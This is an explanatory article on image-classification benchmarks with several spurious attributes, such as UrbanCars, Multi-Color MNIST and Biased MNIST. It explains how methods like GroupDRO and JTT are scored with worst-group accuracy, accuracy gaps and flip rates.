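# Image benchmarks with several spurious attributes for testing shortcut mitigation

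## Why one spurious attribute is not enough for a test

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". It is trained on labelled pictures and can learn any rule that reproduces the labels, even one based on something other than the object being classified. Most photographs of ducks have water in them, so a classifier can get most of them right by detecting water. A property like this, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class, is a *spurious attribute*. The property that does define the class, here the bird, is the *core feature*. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious attribute. Shortcuts fail when the spurious attribute no longer matches the label, as in a photograph of a duck on a lawn.

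Researchers build datasets with a known spurious attribute to measure how much a classifier depends on it and whether a training method reduces that dependence. Most of these datasets have one such attribute, but some have two or more because a good score on a single-attribute dataset is ambiguous. Waterbirds, one of the most widely used single-attribute datasets, shows how the tests work and where the ambiguity comes from.

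### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. This percentage is the *correlation strength*, the share of a class's training images that have the attribute value typical of that class. An image is *aligned* if it has the typical value and *conflicting* if it does not. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background does not predict the class.

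A *group* is all the images that share the same label and attribute value. Waterbirds has four groups of very unequal size. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training images:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

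Here $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction for image $x_i$ gets further from its label $y_i$. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1% of the terms in this average. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but misclassify every image whose background conflicts with the bird.

Actual ERM models do use the bird to some extent. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) reports ERM accuracies on Waterbirds of 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The average is still 97.3%, because by convention it weights each group by its share of the training data. The main figure reported is therefore usually *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any group, which here is 72.6%.

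The ERM baseline's accuracy varies considerably with tuning. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on the same dataset with standard settings and 63.7% after a wider search. A gain of a few points over another paper's ERM figure is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

### Three families of methods

A *single-shortcut method* is a mitigation method developed and tuned on data with one spurious attribute. These methods fall roughly into three families, according to what the developer has to know in advance.

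Methods in one family need *group labels*, annotations that record which group each training image belongs to. The standard example is GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the largest group loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

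where group $g$ contains $n_g$ images. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weight where the loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the group that the image comes from. A small group with a high loss then pulls on the model as hard as a large one would.

GroupDRO's objective, minimizing the largest group loss, is not sufficient by itself. A large neural network can fit every training image perfectly, and then both the largest group loss and the average loss are near zero, which leaves GroupDRO nothing to correct. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, GroupDRO and ERM with standard settings had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. GroupDRO did clearly better than ERM once the experimenters stopped the network from fitting every image, either with a strong penalty on large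 parameters or by ending training early. In their most thorough comparison on Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 91.4% on the worst group, against 63.7% for ERM.

Group labels are expensive to collect, so a second family of methods infers the attribute from a model's early errors instead. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary ERM model, repeats the training images it misclassifies several times in the data, and trains a second model on the result. This works to the extent that the errors are concentrated in conflicting images. Liu and colleagues found that in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the errors, and the errors included 87.5% of all the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%. JTT still needs group labels on the validation set, the held-out images that developers use to choose settings.

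Methods in the remaining family edit the images so that the attribute stops predicting the label. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of style transfer, which repaints a picture with a different texture. The developer must know which attribute to edit but does not have to annotate it in each image.

### What a good score leaves open

Suppose a new method lifts worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60% to 90%. This is evidence that the model's predictions no longer depend much on the background, but it does not show that the model now recognises birds. If the pictures contain a second, unannotated cue that also predicts the label, the model may be using that cue instead.

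Suppose that 95% of the waterbird photographs came from a camera that leaves a faint blue tint, and 95% of the landbird photographs from a camera that does not. The tint would remain on the bird when it was placed on a new background, and balancing the backgrounds in the test set would not change the tint's correlation with the class. A classifier that detected only the tint and ignored the bird would score about 95% in all four groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be higher than GroupDRO's 91.4%. To expose this shortcut, the experimenter would need test images in which the tint also varies independently of the class, and would need to score the tinted and untinted birds separately.

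Using extra attributes in training does not improve a test if the scoring leaves them out. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave GroupDRO five attributes at once: lipstick as a stand-in for gender, plus four they regarded as distractors, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Together with the label, these make 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups of hair colour and gender was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when GroupDRO had the gender labels alone and 37.8% for ERM. This is decent evidence that imperfect labels do limited harm. But because they measured accuracy only over groups defined by hair colour and gender, the result doesn't establish whether the model had come to depend on some other cue.

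The *whac-a-mole effect* occurs when a model relies less on one spurious attribute but more on another than it would under ERM. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole brings up another.

Real pictures often have more than one spurious cue. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues compare Waterbirds with the volleyball class of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and mark two shortcuts for volleyball, the background and an object that tends to appear in the same picture. This is an illustration, and the slides do not include measurements of how much a classifier depends on either cue. Singla and Feizi (2021) provide more systematic evidence in *Salient ImageNet*. They inspected the internal features that a trained network uses for ImageNet classes and found at least one spurious feature for 93 classes. For three classes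 (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five of the features they inspected were spurious, although five features inside a network need not correspond to five separate things in the picture.

Chest radiographs are the best-documented case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive and negative images from different sources, as several published systems had done. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis. These differences included the style of the laterality markers (the tags that show left and right), arrows and other annotations, the patient's position, and the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers confirmed two of these cues by editing images. Replacing a marker with one more typical of COVID-positive images raised the predicted odds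 of COVID-19 by more than random patch swaps could explain. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds.

The same networks lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues argue that the remaining half cannot be assumed to reflect only disease, because patient position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both collections and so remained useful as a shortcut. A test at a new hospital can thus have the same weakness as Waterbirds, since it removes one cue and leaves another in place.

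An earlier study of pneumonia detection suggests that such cues would be hard to find and remove one at a time. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that a network could identify which hospital system had produced a radiograph more than 99.9% of the time for two large systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of one system's images and 1.2% of the other's, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease ranks above one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) Laterality labels helped the network to recognise the hospital, but so did many other regions of the image. Blacking out the labels would probably not have been enough to hide the hospital, though Zech and colleagues did not test this and say that they could not identify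 every factor at work.

### Several attributes, or several values of one attribute

Papers on this subject use similar language for two different designs. In one design, each image has two or more spurious attributes, each of which predicts the label by itself. UrbanCars is the clearest example. Every image shows a car, whose type is the label, with a background and a second object that both correlate with the car's type. In the other design, each image has a single spurious attribute that takes several values, and different values go with different classes. Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds in various settings, uses this design.

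The term "spurious attribute" can refer to a property or to one of its values, which makes the two easy to confuse. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call each of the six backgrounds in *Spawrious* a spurious attribute, so they count six. But each image shows a dog in front of only one background, so if we count by property, the dataset has one spurious attribute, the background, with six values.

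If a method stops a model from using the background in UrbanCars, the second object still predicts the label, so the model can rely on that object instead. In Spawrious, a model that stops using the background has only the dog left, unless the image generator has introduced an unintended cue. A poor score on Spawrious therefore suggests that the method failed to break the dependence on the background, and it cannot by itself demonstrate a whac-a-mole effect. Spawrious has a more complicated link between background and label than Waterbirds does. Its *one-to-one* versions tie each class to its own background, and its *many-to-many* versions tie a set of classes to a set of backgrounds.

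Five datasets, or families of datasets, carry most of the evidence on these questions:

- Multi-colour MNIST variants add several colours to images of handwritten digits, each colour predicting the digit, so they have several attributes.
- UrbanCars also has several attributes, which Li and colleagues control by pasting a car and a second object onto a chosen background.
- MultiCelebA selects photographs of celebrities in which more than one annotated trait predicts the label, and it too belongs to the several-attribute kind.
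- Spawrious consists of artificially generated photographs of four dog breeds and has one attribute with several values.
- MetaShift sorts ordinary photographs by the surroundings of the object. Lynch and colleagues point out that the collection does not itself impose a correlation between surroundings and label, so researchers create one by choosing subsets, typically with one attribute (the surroundings) and several values.

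## Specifying and scoring several correlations at once

Datasets that control several spurious attributes directly, such as UrbanCars and the multi-colour MNIST variants, share a basic design. Each image has a label $y$ and attributes $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and the designer chooses a correlation strength $s_j$ for each attribute. Usually the designer also makes the attributes independent of one another once the label is fixed. For two attributes this means

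$$P(a_1, a_2 \mid y) = P(a_1 \mid y)\,P(a_2 \mid y)$$

The share of a class that conflicts on a chosen set $F$ of attributes and is aligned on all the others is then a product:

$$\prod_{j \in F} (1 - s_j) \prod_{j \notin F} s_j$$

If the label and the attributes are all binary, each of the two classes has $2^k$ combinations of attribute values, which makes $2^{k+1}$ groups.

### Group sizes in UrbanCars

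In UrbanCars, the car's body type, the background and the pasted second object are each either "urban" or "country", so there are eight groups. Li and colleagues set both correlation strengths to 0.95, the figure used in Waterbirds. Each class has 4,000 training images, divided according to the product rule as follows.

| Background | Second object | Share of class | Training images per class | ERM accuracy |
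|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 90.25% | 3,610 | 99.2% |
| conflicting | aligned | 4.75% | 190 | 82.3% |
| aligned | conflicting | 4.75% | 190 | 86.4% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 0.25% | 10 | 28.4% |

The last column is calculated from the ERM results that Li and colleagues published, and it averages over the two classes. Accuracy falls by 13 to 17 points when one cue is misleading and by about 70 when both are. This is unsurprising given the training distribution. Background and object agree with each other in 90.5% of the training images, and when they agree, they match the correct class 99.7% of the time. Learning to overrule two cues that agree therefore barely lowers a model's average loss.

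The independence assumption matters because the two strengths alone do not fix the group sizes. With both strengths at 0.95, the number of images per class that conflict on both attributes could be anything from 0 to 200, and it is 10 if the attributes are independent. At 200, no image would conflict on just one attribute, so nothing in the training data would separate the background from the object. Cues with a common source may well not be independent. In the chest radiographs that DeGrave and colleagues studied, for example, marker style and patient position both varied with where the image came from.

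Correlation strength also describes the data, not how much a model relies on each attribute. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST, in which a handwritten digit sits in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven attributes correlate with the digit, all with strength 0.7, including its colour, the background colour, the texture and the digit's position in the grid. The networks made little use of position. Accuracy on digits in their typical position was only 2.2 to 8.7 points higher than on digits elsewhere. When the researchers added layers that give the network coordinates, the difference grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. A designer who builds in a correlation therefore still has to check that an ERM model uses it.

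### More attributes, emptier groups

Group sizes shrink quickly as attributes are added. With four attributes at 0.95 and 4,000 images per class, the expected number of images that conflict on all four is $4{,}000 \times 0.05^4 = 0.025$ per class, so a class has about a one in forty chance of containing even one. Each of the four groups that conflict on exactly three attributes expects about half an image per class. GroupDRO takes its maximum over the groups present in the training data, and reweighting only changes the weight of existing images, so neither can give weight to an empty group.

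The object also becomes less necessary. A classifier that ignored it and took a majority vote among the four cues, guessing when they tied, would label 99.3% of such a training set correctly.

Alavi (2026) tested this case in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The network had to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating as the four cues. ERM scored 99.2% on test images distributed like the training set, almost exactly what the cues alone would give, and 0.0% on the worst group. On the worst group, GroupDRO reached 34.4%, JTT 0.2%, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of an ERM network on balanced data, 43.6%. When Alavi randomised all four cues in every training image, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% this network can reach from the animal alone. The low scores therefore reflect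 a hard task as well as empty groups. Alavi is the sole author and discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory, write the code and interpret the results, so a replication would be welcome.

In Biased MNIST, seven attributes with ten values each make ten million combinations for every digit. Shrestha and colleagues tested methods that use group labels by giving them the labels for one attribute, then two, and so on up to all seven. GroupDRO's accuracy fell as they added labels, and it was always below ERM's. The number of groups is not the only factor, however. In a visual question-answering test in the same paper, GroupDRO scored 46.9% with 2 groups, 10.8% with 115 and 19.4% with 133,328, while ERM scored 44.8%.

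### In-distribution accuracy and worst-group accuracy

In-distribution accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data, as for Waterbirds. Li and colleagues report 97.6% for ERM on UrbanCars, whose test set is also balanced. The images that conflict on both attributes have a combined weight of 0.25%, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose 0.25 percentage points.

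Worst-group accuracy is usually the accuracy of a group in which both attributes conflict with the class, so it can rise while a whac-a-mole effect lowers accuracy on images where only one does. Li and colleagues rejected it as the only measure for UrbanCars for this reason.

When Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and trained JTT on it, worst-group accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ERM. But on images where only the second object conflicts with the label, JTT's accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 88.4% for ERM.

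Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. Alavi's test set has 125 images in each of the eight groups, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of test images alone. Taking the minimum of eight noisy accuracies also biases the result slightly downward. But unlike the gaps described next, worst-group accuracy is an absolute accuracy, so a model cannot improve it by getting worse elsewhere.

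### The three gaps

Li and colleagues replaced the single number with three gaps. Write $A_{\text{ID}}$ for in-distribution accuracy, $A_{\text{bg}}$ and $A_{\text{obj}}$ for accuracy on images where only the background or only the object conflicts, and $A_{\text{both}}$ for accuracy where both do. Then

$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{bg}} - A_{\text{ID}}, \qquad \text{object gap} = A_{\text{obj}} - A_{\text{ID}}, \qquad \text{combined gap} = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{ID}}$$

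ERM's accuracy gaps are -15.3 points for the background, -11.2 for the object and -69.2 for both together. These gaps separate the effects of the two attributes, which worst-group accuracy cannot do. Li and colleagues diagnose the whac-a-mole effect by checking whether a method's background or object gap is wider than ERM's.

The best gap is zero, and a positive gap does not indicate better performance. As in Waterbirds, a classifier that looks only at the background scores 95% in distribution and 0% wherever the background conflicts with the label, so its background gap is -95. It classifies every image correctly when only the object conflicts, so its object gap is +5. The object gap is positive because relying on the background lowers in-distribution accuracy below 100%.

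Because a gap is a difference, a model that is poor everywhere can also score well on it. In the extreme case, a model that answers "urban" for every picture is right half the time in each row of the table above, so all three gaps are zero, but its worst-group accuracy is also zero.

Group subsampling (SUBG), which discards training images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, is a milder, real example of this. With labels for both attributes, Li and colleagues measured a combined gap of only -6.3 points for SUBG, against -69.2 for ERM. But its in-distribution accuracy was 71.1%, so it classified only about 65% of the both-conflicting images correctly. GroupDRO had a wider combined gap of -16.4, but its in-distribution accuracy was 91.6%, so it classified about 75% of the same images correctly, about ten points more than SUBG. The "domain independent" method, which fits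 a separate output layer for each combination of background and object, had a combined gap of +0.4 and an in-distribution accuracy of 89.0%, so it classified about 89% of them correctly.

The group sizes explain SUBG's low accuracy. If there are eight groups and the smallest has 10 images, SUBG trains on only 80 of 8,000 images. In Waterbirds, which has four groups and 56 images in the smallest, it trains on 224. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), which introduced SUBG, reports that the method came within 1.7 points of GroupDRO on average across several benchmarks. A method that does well when one attribute creates the rare group can therefore have too few images to train on when a second attribute is added.

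A gap should therefore be read alongside the in-distribution accuracy, and adding the two gives the accuracy on the conflicting images. In Alavi's JTT result, the object gap widened from -10.1 to -16.4 while in-distribution accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. Accuracy on the conflicting images therefore fell from 88.4% to 75.8%, a loss of 12.6 points, which is twice the 6.3-point change in the gap.

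Small differences between gaps deserve little weight. Li and colleagues count AugMix, a general image-augmentation method, as amplifying the object shortcut because its object gap is -12.1, compared with -11.2 for ERM. Each figure is based on about 250 test images, so the sampling error on an accuracy near 86% is roughly 2 points. Testing both models on the same images reduces that error, and averaging over six training runs reduces the variation between runs, but a difference of 0.9 points is still weak evidence that AugMix amplifies the shortcut.

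### The aligned/conflicting grid

A benchmark can avoid the problem with differences by reporting the accuracies themselves, in a grid with one cell for each combination of aligned and conflicting attributes. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, did this for Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right halves of the background each have a colour that correlates with the digit. They set the correlation to 0.99 for the left colour and 0.95 for the right, on the grounds that real cues are rarely equally strong. Their results show why the whole grid is worth printing, both for ERM and for Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that are hard for that network.

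| Left colour (0.99) | Right colour (0.95) | ERM | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% |
| conflicting | aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Average of the four | | 57.4% | 52.0% |

The lowest cells are 5.2% and 4.7%, so the two models are about equally bad by worst-cell accuracy. Their averages, which the paper calls unbiased accuracy, are also fairly close. But the models fail in different cells, because ERM follows the left colour most of the time and LfF follows the right colour almost completely.

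The average in the last row belongs to a family of measures that Shrestha and colleagues defined. If $p_g$ is the share of the training data in group $g$ and $\text{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy there, then

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives in-distribution accuracy, $\alpha = 0$ counts all groups equally, and negative values give the rare groups more weight than the common ones. For ERM on UrbanCars, the accuracies in the first table give 97.6% at $\alpha = 1$, about 74% at $\alpha = 0$ and about 34% at $\alpha = -1$. The same model can score nearly perfectly or below chance depending on $\alpha$, so an "average accuracy" means little unless the paper states the weights.

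The grid doubles in size with every binary attribute, reaching 16 cells for four. Each cell also pools the classes, so a model that always answers "urban" would score 50% in every cell, hiding the fact that it gets every country car wrong.

### Flip rate

All the measures so far compare accuracy on different images. The flip rate measures how often a model's prediction changes when one cue is edited and the rest of the same image is left alone. It needs no group labels, but it does need a clean way to make the edit. Alavi could do this for UrbanCars by storing the car, the second object and the background as separate layers. No such exact edit exists for gender in a photograph of a face.

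Flip rates can disagree with gaps, as they do for JTT on UrbanCars. JTT's object gap was wider than ERM's, which suggests that it relies more on the second object, but swapping that object changed only 13.7% of its predictions, compared with 18.0% for ERM. The two measures use different images. The object gap is measured on images whose background is aligned, where a model that has stopped using the background can no longer use it to counter a misleading object. The flip rate is measured on images with every combination of cues. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more sensitive to the remaining cue. The JTT figures come from three runs, and the object gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across them, so the disagreement is only suggestive.

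The flip rate misses redundant cues. If several cues all point to the same class, changing one doesn't change the prediction because the others still support it, so the flip rate is low even if the model uses only cues. When Alavi added four more cues to the cat-and-dog task, for a total of eight, a test based on flip rates found no shortcut in three of five runs. A finer measure, the average change in the margin between the model's scores for the two classes, detected all eight cues, because a cue can shift the scores without changing the predicted class.

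The scale of the flip rate also depends on how the experimenter makes the swap. In Alavi's Waterbirds test, the new background is randomly land or water, so about half the swaps don't change the background type. A classifier that used only the background would therefore have a flip rate of about 50% rather than 100%.

### Choosing the model with group labels

Training produces many candidate models, one for each combination of stopping point and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and researchers usually choose among them using a validation set. Li and colleagues chose the stopping epoch for every UrbanCars method by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For methods that use no group labels in training, they computed this accuracy over all eight groups, so methods described as label-free still relied on group labels to decide when to stop.

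Because the validation set is balanced, it is informative even without attribute labels. Only 20 images in the whole training set conflict on both attributes, but in Alavi's rebuild 250 of the 1,000 validation images do, so plain average accuracy on the validation set favours models that cope with misleading cues.

Three papers consistently report that worst-group accuracy falls when models are tuned without group labels, though all three use data where one attribute defines the groups. Liu and colleagues found that it dropped sharply on Waterbirds and CelebA for JTT, LfF and a third method, none of which use group labels in training, when they tuned for average validation accuracy instead. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reports a decline for every method it compared. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a decline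 on CelebA when the stopping point is chosen without group labels.

Evidence on UrbanCars itself is thinner. Alavi tested Sebra, another method that trains without group labels, and got a worst-group accuracy of 60.3% at the last epoch and 67.7% at the epoch chosen using group-labelled validation data. The standard deviations over three runs were 12.5 and 5.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The kind of validation label hardly mattered for ERM. Li and colleagues got combined gaps of -69.2 with labels for both attributes, -68.5 with labels for the background alone and -68.8 with labels for the object alone. Presumably ERM did poorly at every epoch on images where both attributes conflict with the class, so choosing a different epoch didn't help.

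The choice of $\alpha$ can also affect which hyperparameters are selected. Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method on CelebA and picked the best by $\text{Acc}(\alpha)$ at each of seven values of $\alpha$ from -1 to 2. Accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, varied widely with $\alpha$ for GroupDRO and for a simpler method that weights images by the inverse of their group's size. The methods whose results varied least did so partly because they never improved on ERM.

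Some researchers have tried to measure this dependence or avoid it. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) defines a "Price of Unawareness", a score that exceeds 1 when a method has lower worst-group accuracy if its model is chosen without group labels than if it is chosen with them. The paper also averages worst-group accuracy over all hyperparameter settings tried, which shows what a user could expect from an uninformed choice.

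*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) replaces the missing labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. It sorts the validation images by true label and by the biased classifier's prediction, then selects the model with the best average accuracy over the resulting cells. With $K$ classes there are $K^2$ cells, regardless of the number of attributes, so UrbanCars would have four cells for its eight groups. If the biased classifier relied mostly on the background, the cells would separate images by background, and the selection could favour a model that relied on the second object instead.

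## Cues drawn or pasted into images: coloured digits and UrbanCars

Benchmark designers can control correlation strengths exactly by adding the cues to the images directly. The simplest method is to colour pictures of digits. A more elaborate one is to cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto new backgrounds. In both cases, the program that generates the images sets the value of every cue, so the attribute labels are known without manual annotation.

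### Two colours behind a digit

MNIST is a large collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Colored MNIST, a common single-shortcut test, gives every digit a typical colour. Zhiheng Li and colleagues extended the idea in Multi-Color MNIST, which they built to test their mitigation method, DebiAN. (Li is also the first author of the UrbanCars paper.) Every digit has one typical colour for the left half of the background (strength 0.99) and one for the right half (0.95).

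The unequal strengths make the left colour the more salient cue, so the dataset can show when a method detects only the stronger cue. The colours are behind the digit because handwritten digits are not always centred. A slanted "1" may lie almost entirely in the right half, so a left colour painted on the digit itself would cover only a few pixels.

Li and colleagues also varied the left strength, keeping the right at 0.95, and trained an ERM model on each version. The image counts below assume that the program picks the two colours independently for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images.

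| Left strength | Training images conflicting on both | ERM accuracy, only left conflicts | ERM accuracy, only right conflicts | ERM accuracy, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 15 | 6.5% | 98.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 30 | 27.5% | 97.1% | 5.2% |
| 0.98 | 60 | 64.4% | 96.6% | 12.4% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 87.0% | 91.1% | 26.0% |

The model's dependence on the left colour falls steeply as the share of counterexamples rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. The strength of the right colour as a cue never changes, but the error rate on images where it alone misleads rises from 1.3% to 8.9% as the left colour becomes a weaker cue. So even in ordinary training, how much a model relies on one cue depends on which other cues are available and how strong they are.

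Two datasets with the same stated correlation strength can also differ a good deal in difficulty depending on where the colour is placed. In single-colour tests with the same kind of network and a correlation strength of 0.95, ERM correctly classified 71.0% of the conflicting images when the colour was on the digit and 55.1% when it filled the background. At 0.99, the figures were 18.7% and 5.4%. The background colour is probably easier to learn because the background has more pixels than the digit.

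### Seven cues in Biased MNIST

In the three-by-three grid of Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues put distracting shapes into cells other than the digit's. The seven attributes that correlate with the digit are:

- the colour of the background
- the colour of the digit
- the position of the digit in the grid
- the type of distracting shape
- the colour of the distracting shapes
- the type of texture
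- the colour of the texture

All seven follow the same rule. The program gives the attribute its typical value for that digit with probability $p$, and otherwise picks one of the nine remaining values at random. If $v_j(y)$ is the typical value of attribute $j$ for digit $y$, then

$$P(a_j = v \mid y) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } v = v_j(y) \\ (1-p)/9 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the default training value of $p = 0.7$, for instance, 70% of the 1s are green and 70% of the 2s are red. The test set uses $p = 0.1$, so all ten values are equally likely and the attribute carries no information about the digit. Position fits the rule only roughly because there are nine cells for ten digits, so at least two digits must share a typical position.

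ERM reached 42.0% on the balanced test set, where guessing would give 10%, and its accuracy varied with each cue as follows.

| Attribute | ERM accuracy, aligned | ERM accuracy, conflicting | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit colour | 74.6% | 38.7% | 35.9 |
| Background colour | 70.3% | 39.1% | 31.2 |
| Texture type | 69.4% | 39.1% | 30.3 |
| Distractor shape | 69.2% | 39.2% | 30.0 |
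| Distractor colour | 68.9% | 39.4% | 29.5 |
| Texture colour | 65.2% | 39.7% | 25.5 |
| Digit position | 48.3% | 41.6% | 6.7 |

Shrestha and colleagues describe distractor shape as the attribute that ERM exploits most, but by these figures it is digit colour. The differences between attributes other than position are small, so their exact order probably means little.

Training and test images differ far more here than in a dataset with two cues. On average, 4.9 of the seven cues are aligned in a training image and 0.7 in a test image. If the program draws the cues independently, about 48% of test images conflict on all seven, compared with 0.02% of training images. Most test images are therefore of a kind that the network has rarely seen in training.

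Li and colleagues object that the seven cues in Biased MNIST share a single strength, which can hide failures that appear only when one cue dominates. Their example is Learning from Failure, which does best on Biased MNIST but detects only the stronger colour on Multi-Color MNIST. The objection applies only to the default setting, because the designer can choose a separate $p$ for each attribute.

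Scores on the two datasets are also on different scales. A classifier that followed one cue perfectly and ignored the digit would get about 10% on Biased MNIST, where the cue matches the digit in one test image out of ten. It would get 50% on Multi-Color MNIST, because the headline average gives aligned and conflicting cells equal weight. A network that scores 52% on Multi-Color MNIST may therefore have learned almost nothing about digits, while one that scores 42% on Biased MNIST has learned something about them.

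### Later variants and confusing names

Biased MNIST exists in more than one form. *OccamNets* (2022) uses 160-by-160-pixel images with a five-by-five grid and six correlated attributes: digit size, digit colour, type of background texture, texture colour, the letters alongside the digit, and letter colour. Digit position, which networks had mostly ignored, is no longer one of them. This version has 50,000 training images, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023) also uses the five-by-five form, with a correlation strength of 0.95.

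This setting is much harsher than 0.7 with seven cues. With independent draws, 73.5% of the training images are aligned on all six attributes, and the expected number of images in the whole training set that conflict on all six is 0.0008. If each attribute has ten values, as in the first form, about 53% of the images in a balanced test set conflict on all six. A result on "Biased MNIST" therefore means little unless the paper gives the grid size and the strength.

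*Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) introduces another variant, Multi-bias MNIST, in which each image contains a digit, an item of clothing, a Japanese character and an English character, each in its own colour. The images are 56 pixels on a side, large enough for four tiles of the original MNIST size. Digit shape is the label, and the other seven properties are the spurious attributes. Three of these are shapes, which may be harder to exploit than a flat colour because the network must learn to recognise them, as it must the digit, but can read a colour from almost any pixel.

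The dataset names are easy to confuse. "BiasedMNIST", written as one word, usually means an older dataset by Bahng and colleagues in which the only spurious attribute is the background colour. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) tests its method on that dataset and on Multi-Color MNIST, so only its Multi-Color MNIST result covers two shortcuts. "Colored MNIST" is also ambiguous. Shrestha and colleagues point out that some papers use it with ten classes and others with two, the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9.

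### Assembling an UrbanCars image

UrbanCars applies the same principle to photographs. Li and colleagues took each part of an image from a different collection.

| Part | Source | Urban | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (the label) | Stanford Cars | 128 models, mostly sedans, hatchbacks, coupes and convertibles | 68 models, mostly SUVs, pickup trucks and vans |
| Background | Places | alley, crosswalk, downtown, gas station, outdoor garage, driveway | forest road, field road, desert road |
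| Second object | LVIS | fire hydrant, stop sign, street sign, parking meter, traffic light | cow, horse, sheep |

The cars in UrbanCars come from Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models with a box marked around the car in each. Li and colleagues ran MaskFormer, a network that divides a picture into labelled regions, to find the car's outline. If it found several cars, they kept the one that best matched the marked box. They then ran MaskFormer again on the cut-out cars and discarded any in which it detected a person. Finally, they merged the 196 models into two classes.

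The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The filter for these scenes is stricter and removes any in which MaskFormer finds a person, a car or one of the objects used as the second cue. Without it, an alley with a fire hydrant could become the background of an image labelled as having a cow as the second object.

The second objects come from LVIS, which already includes outlines of individual objects, so Li and colleagues did not need a segmentation network for them. They dropped every object whose outline is in separate pieces, since this usually means that something in front was hiding part of it.

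The program then assembles the picture:

1. It resizes the background to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. It draws a square around the car, with sides as long as the longer side of the car's bounding box, scales the square to half the width of the image (128 pixels) and pastes the car in the centre.
3. It does the same with the second object, but scales the square to a quarter of the width (64 pixels) and pastes the object on the right.

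A centred car leaves a 64-pixel strip on each side, just wide enough for the second object. At least 69% of the image is still background, so the background cue covers far more area than the second object.

The scaling also removes information about size. A Hummer and a Smart car end up with the same longest dimension, so a classifier has to tell urban from country cars by shape and surface detail. It also makes some proportions odd, and a fire hydrant can be half as tall as the car next to it is long.

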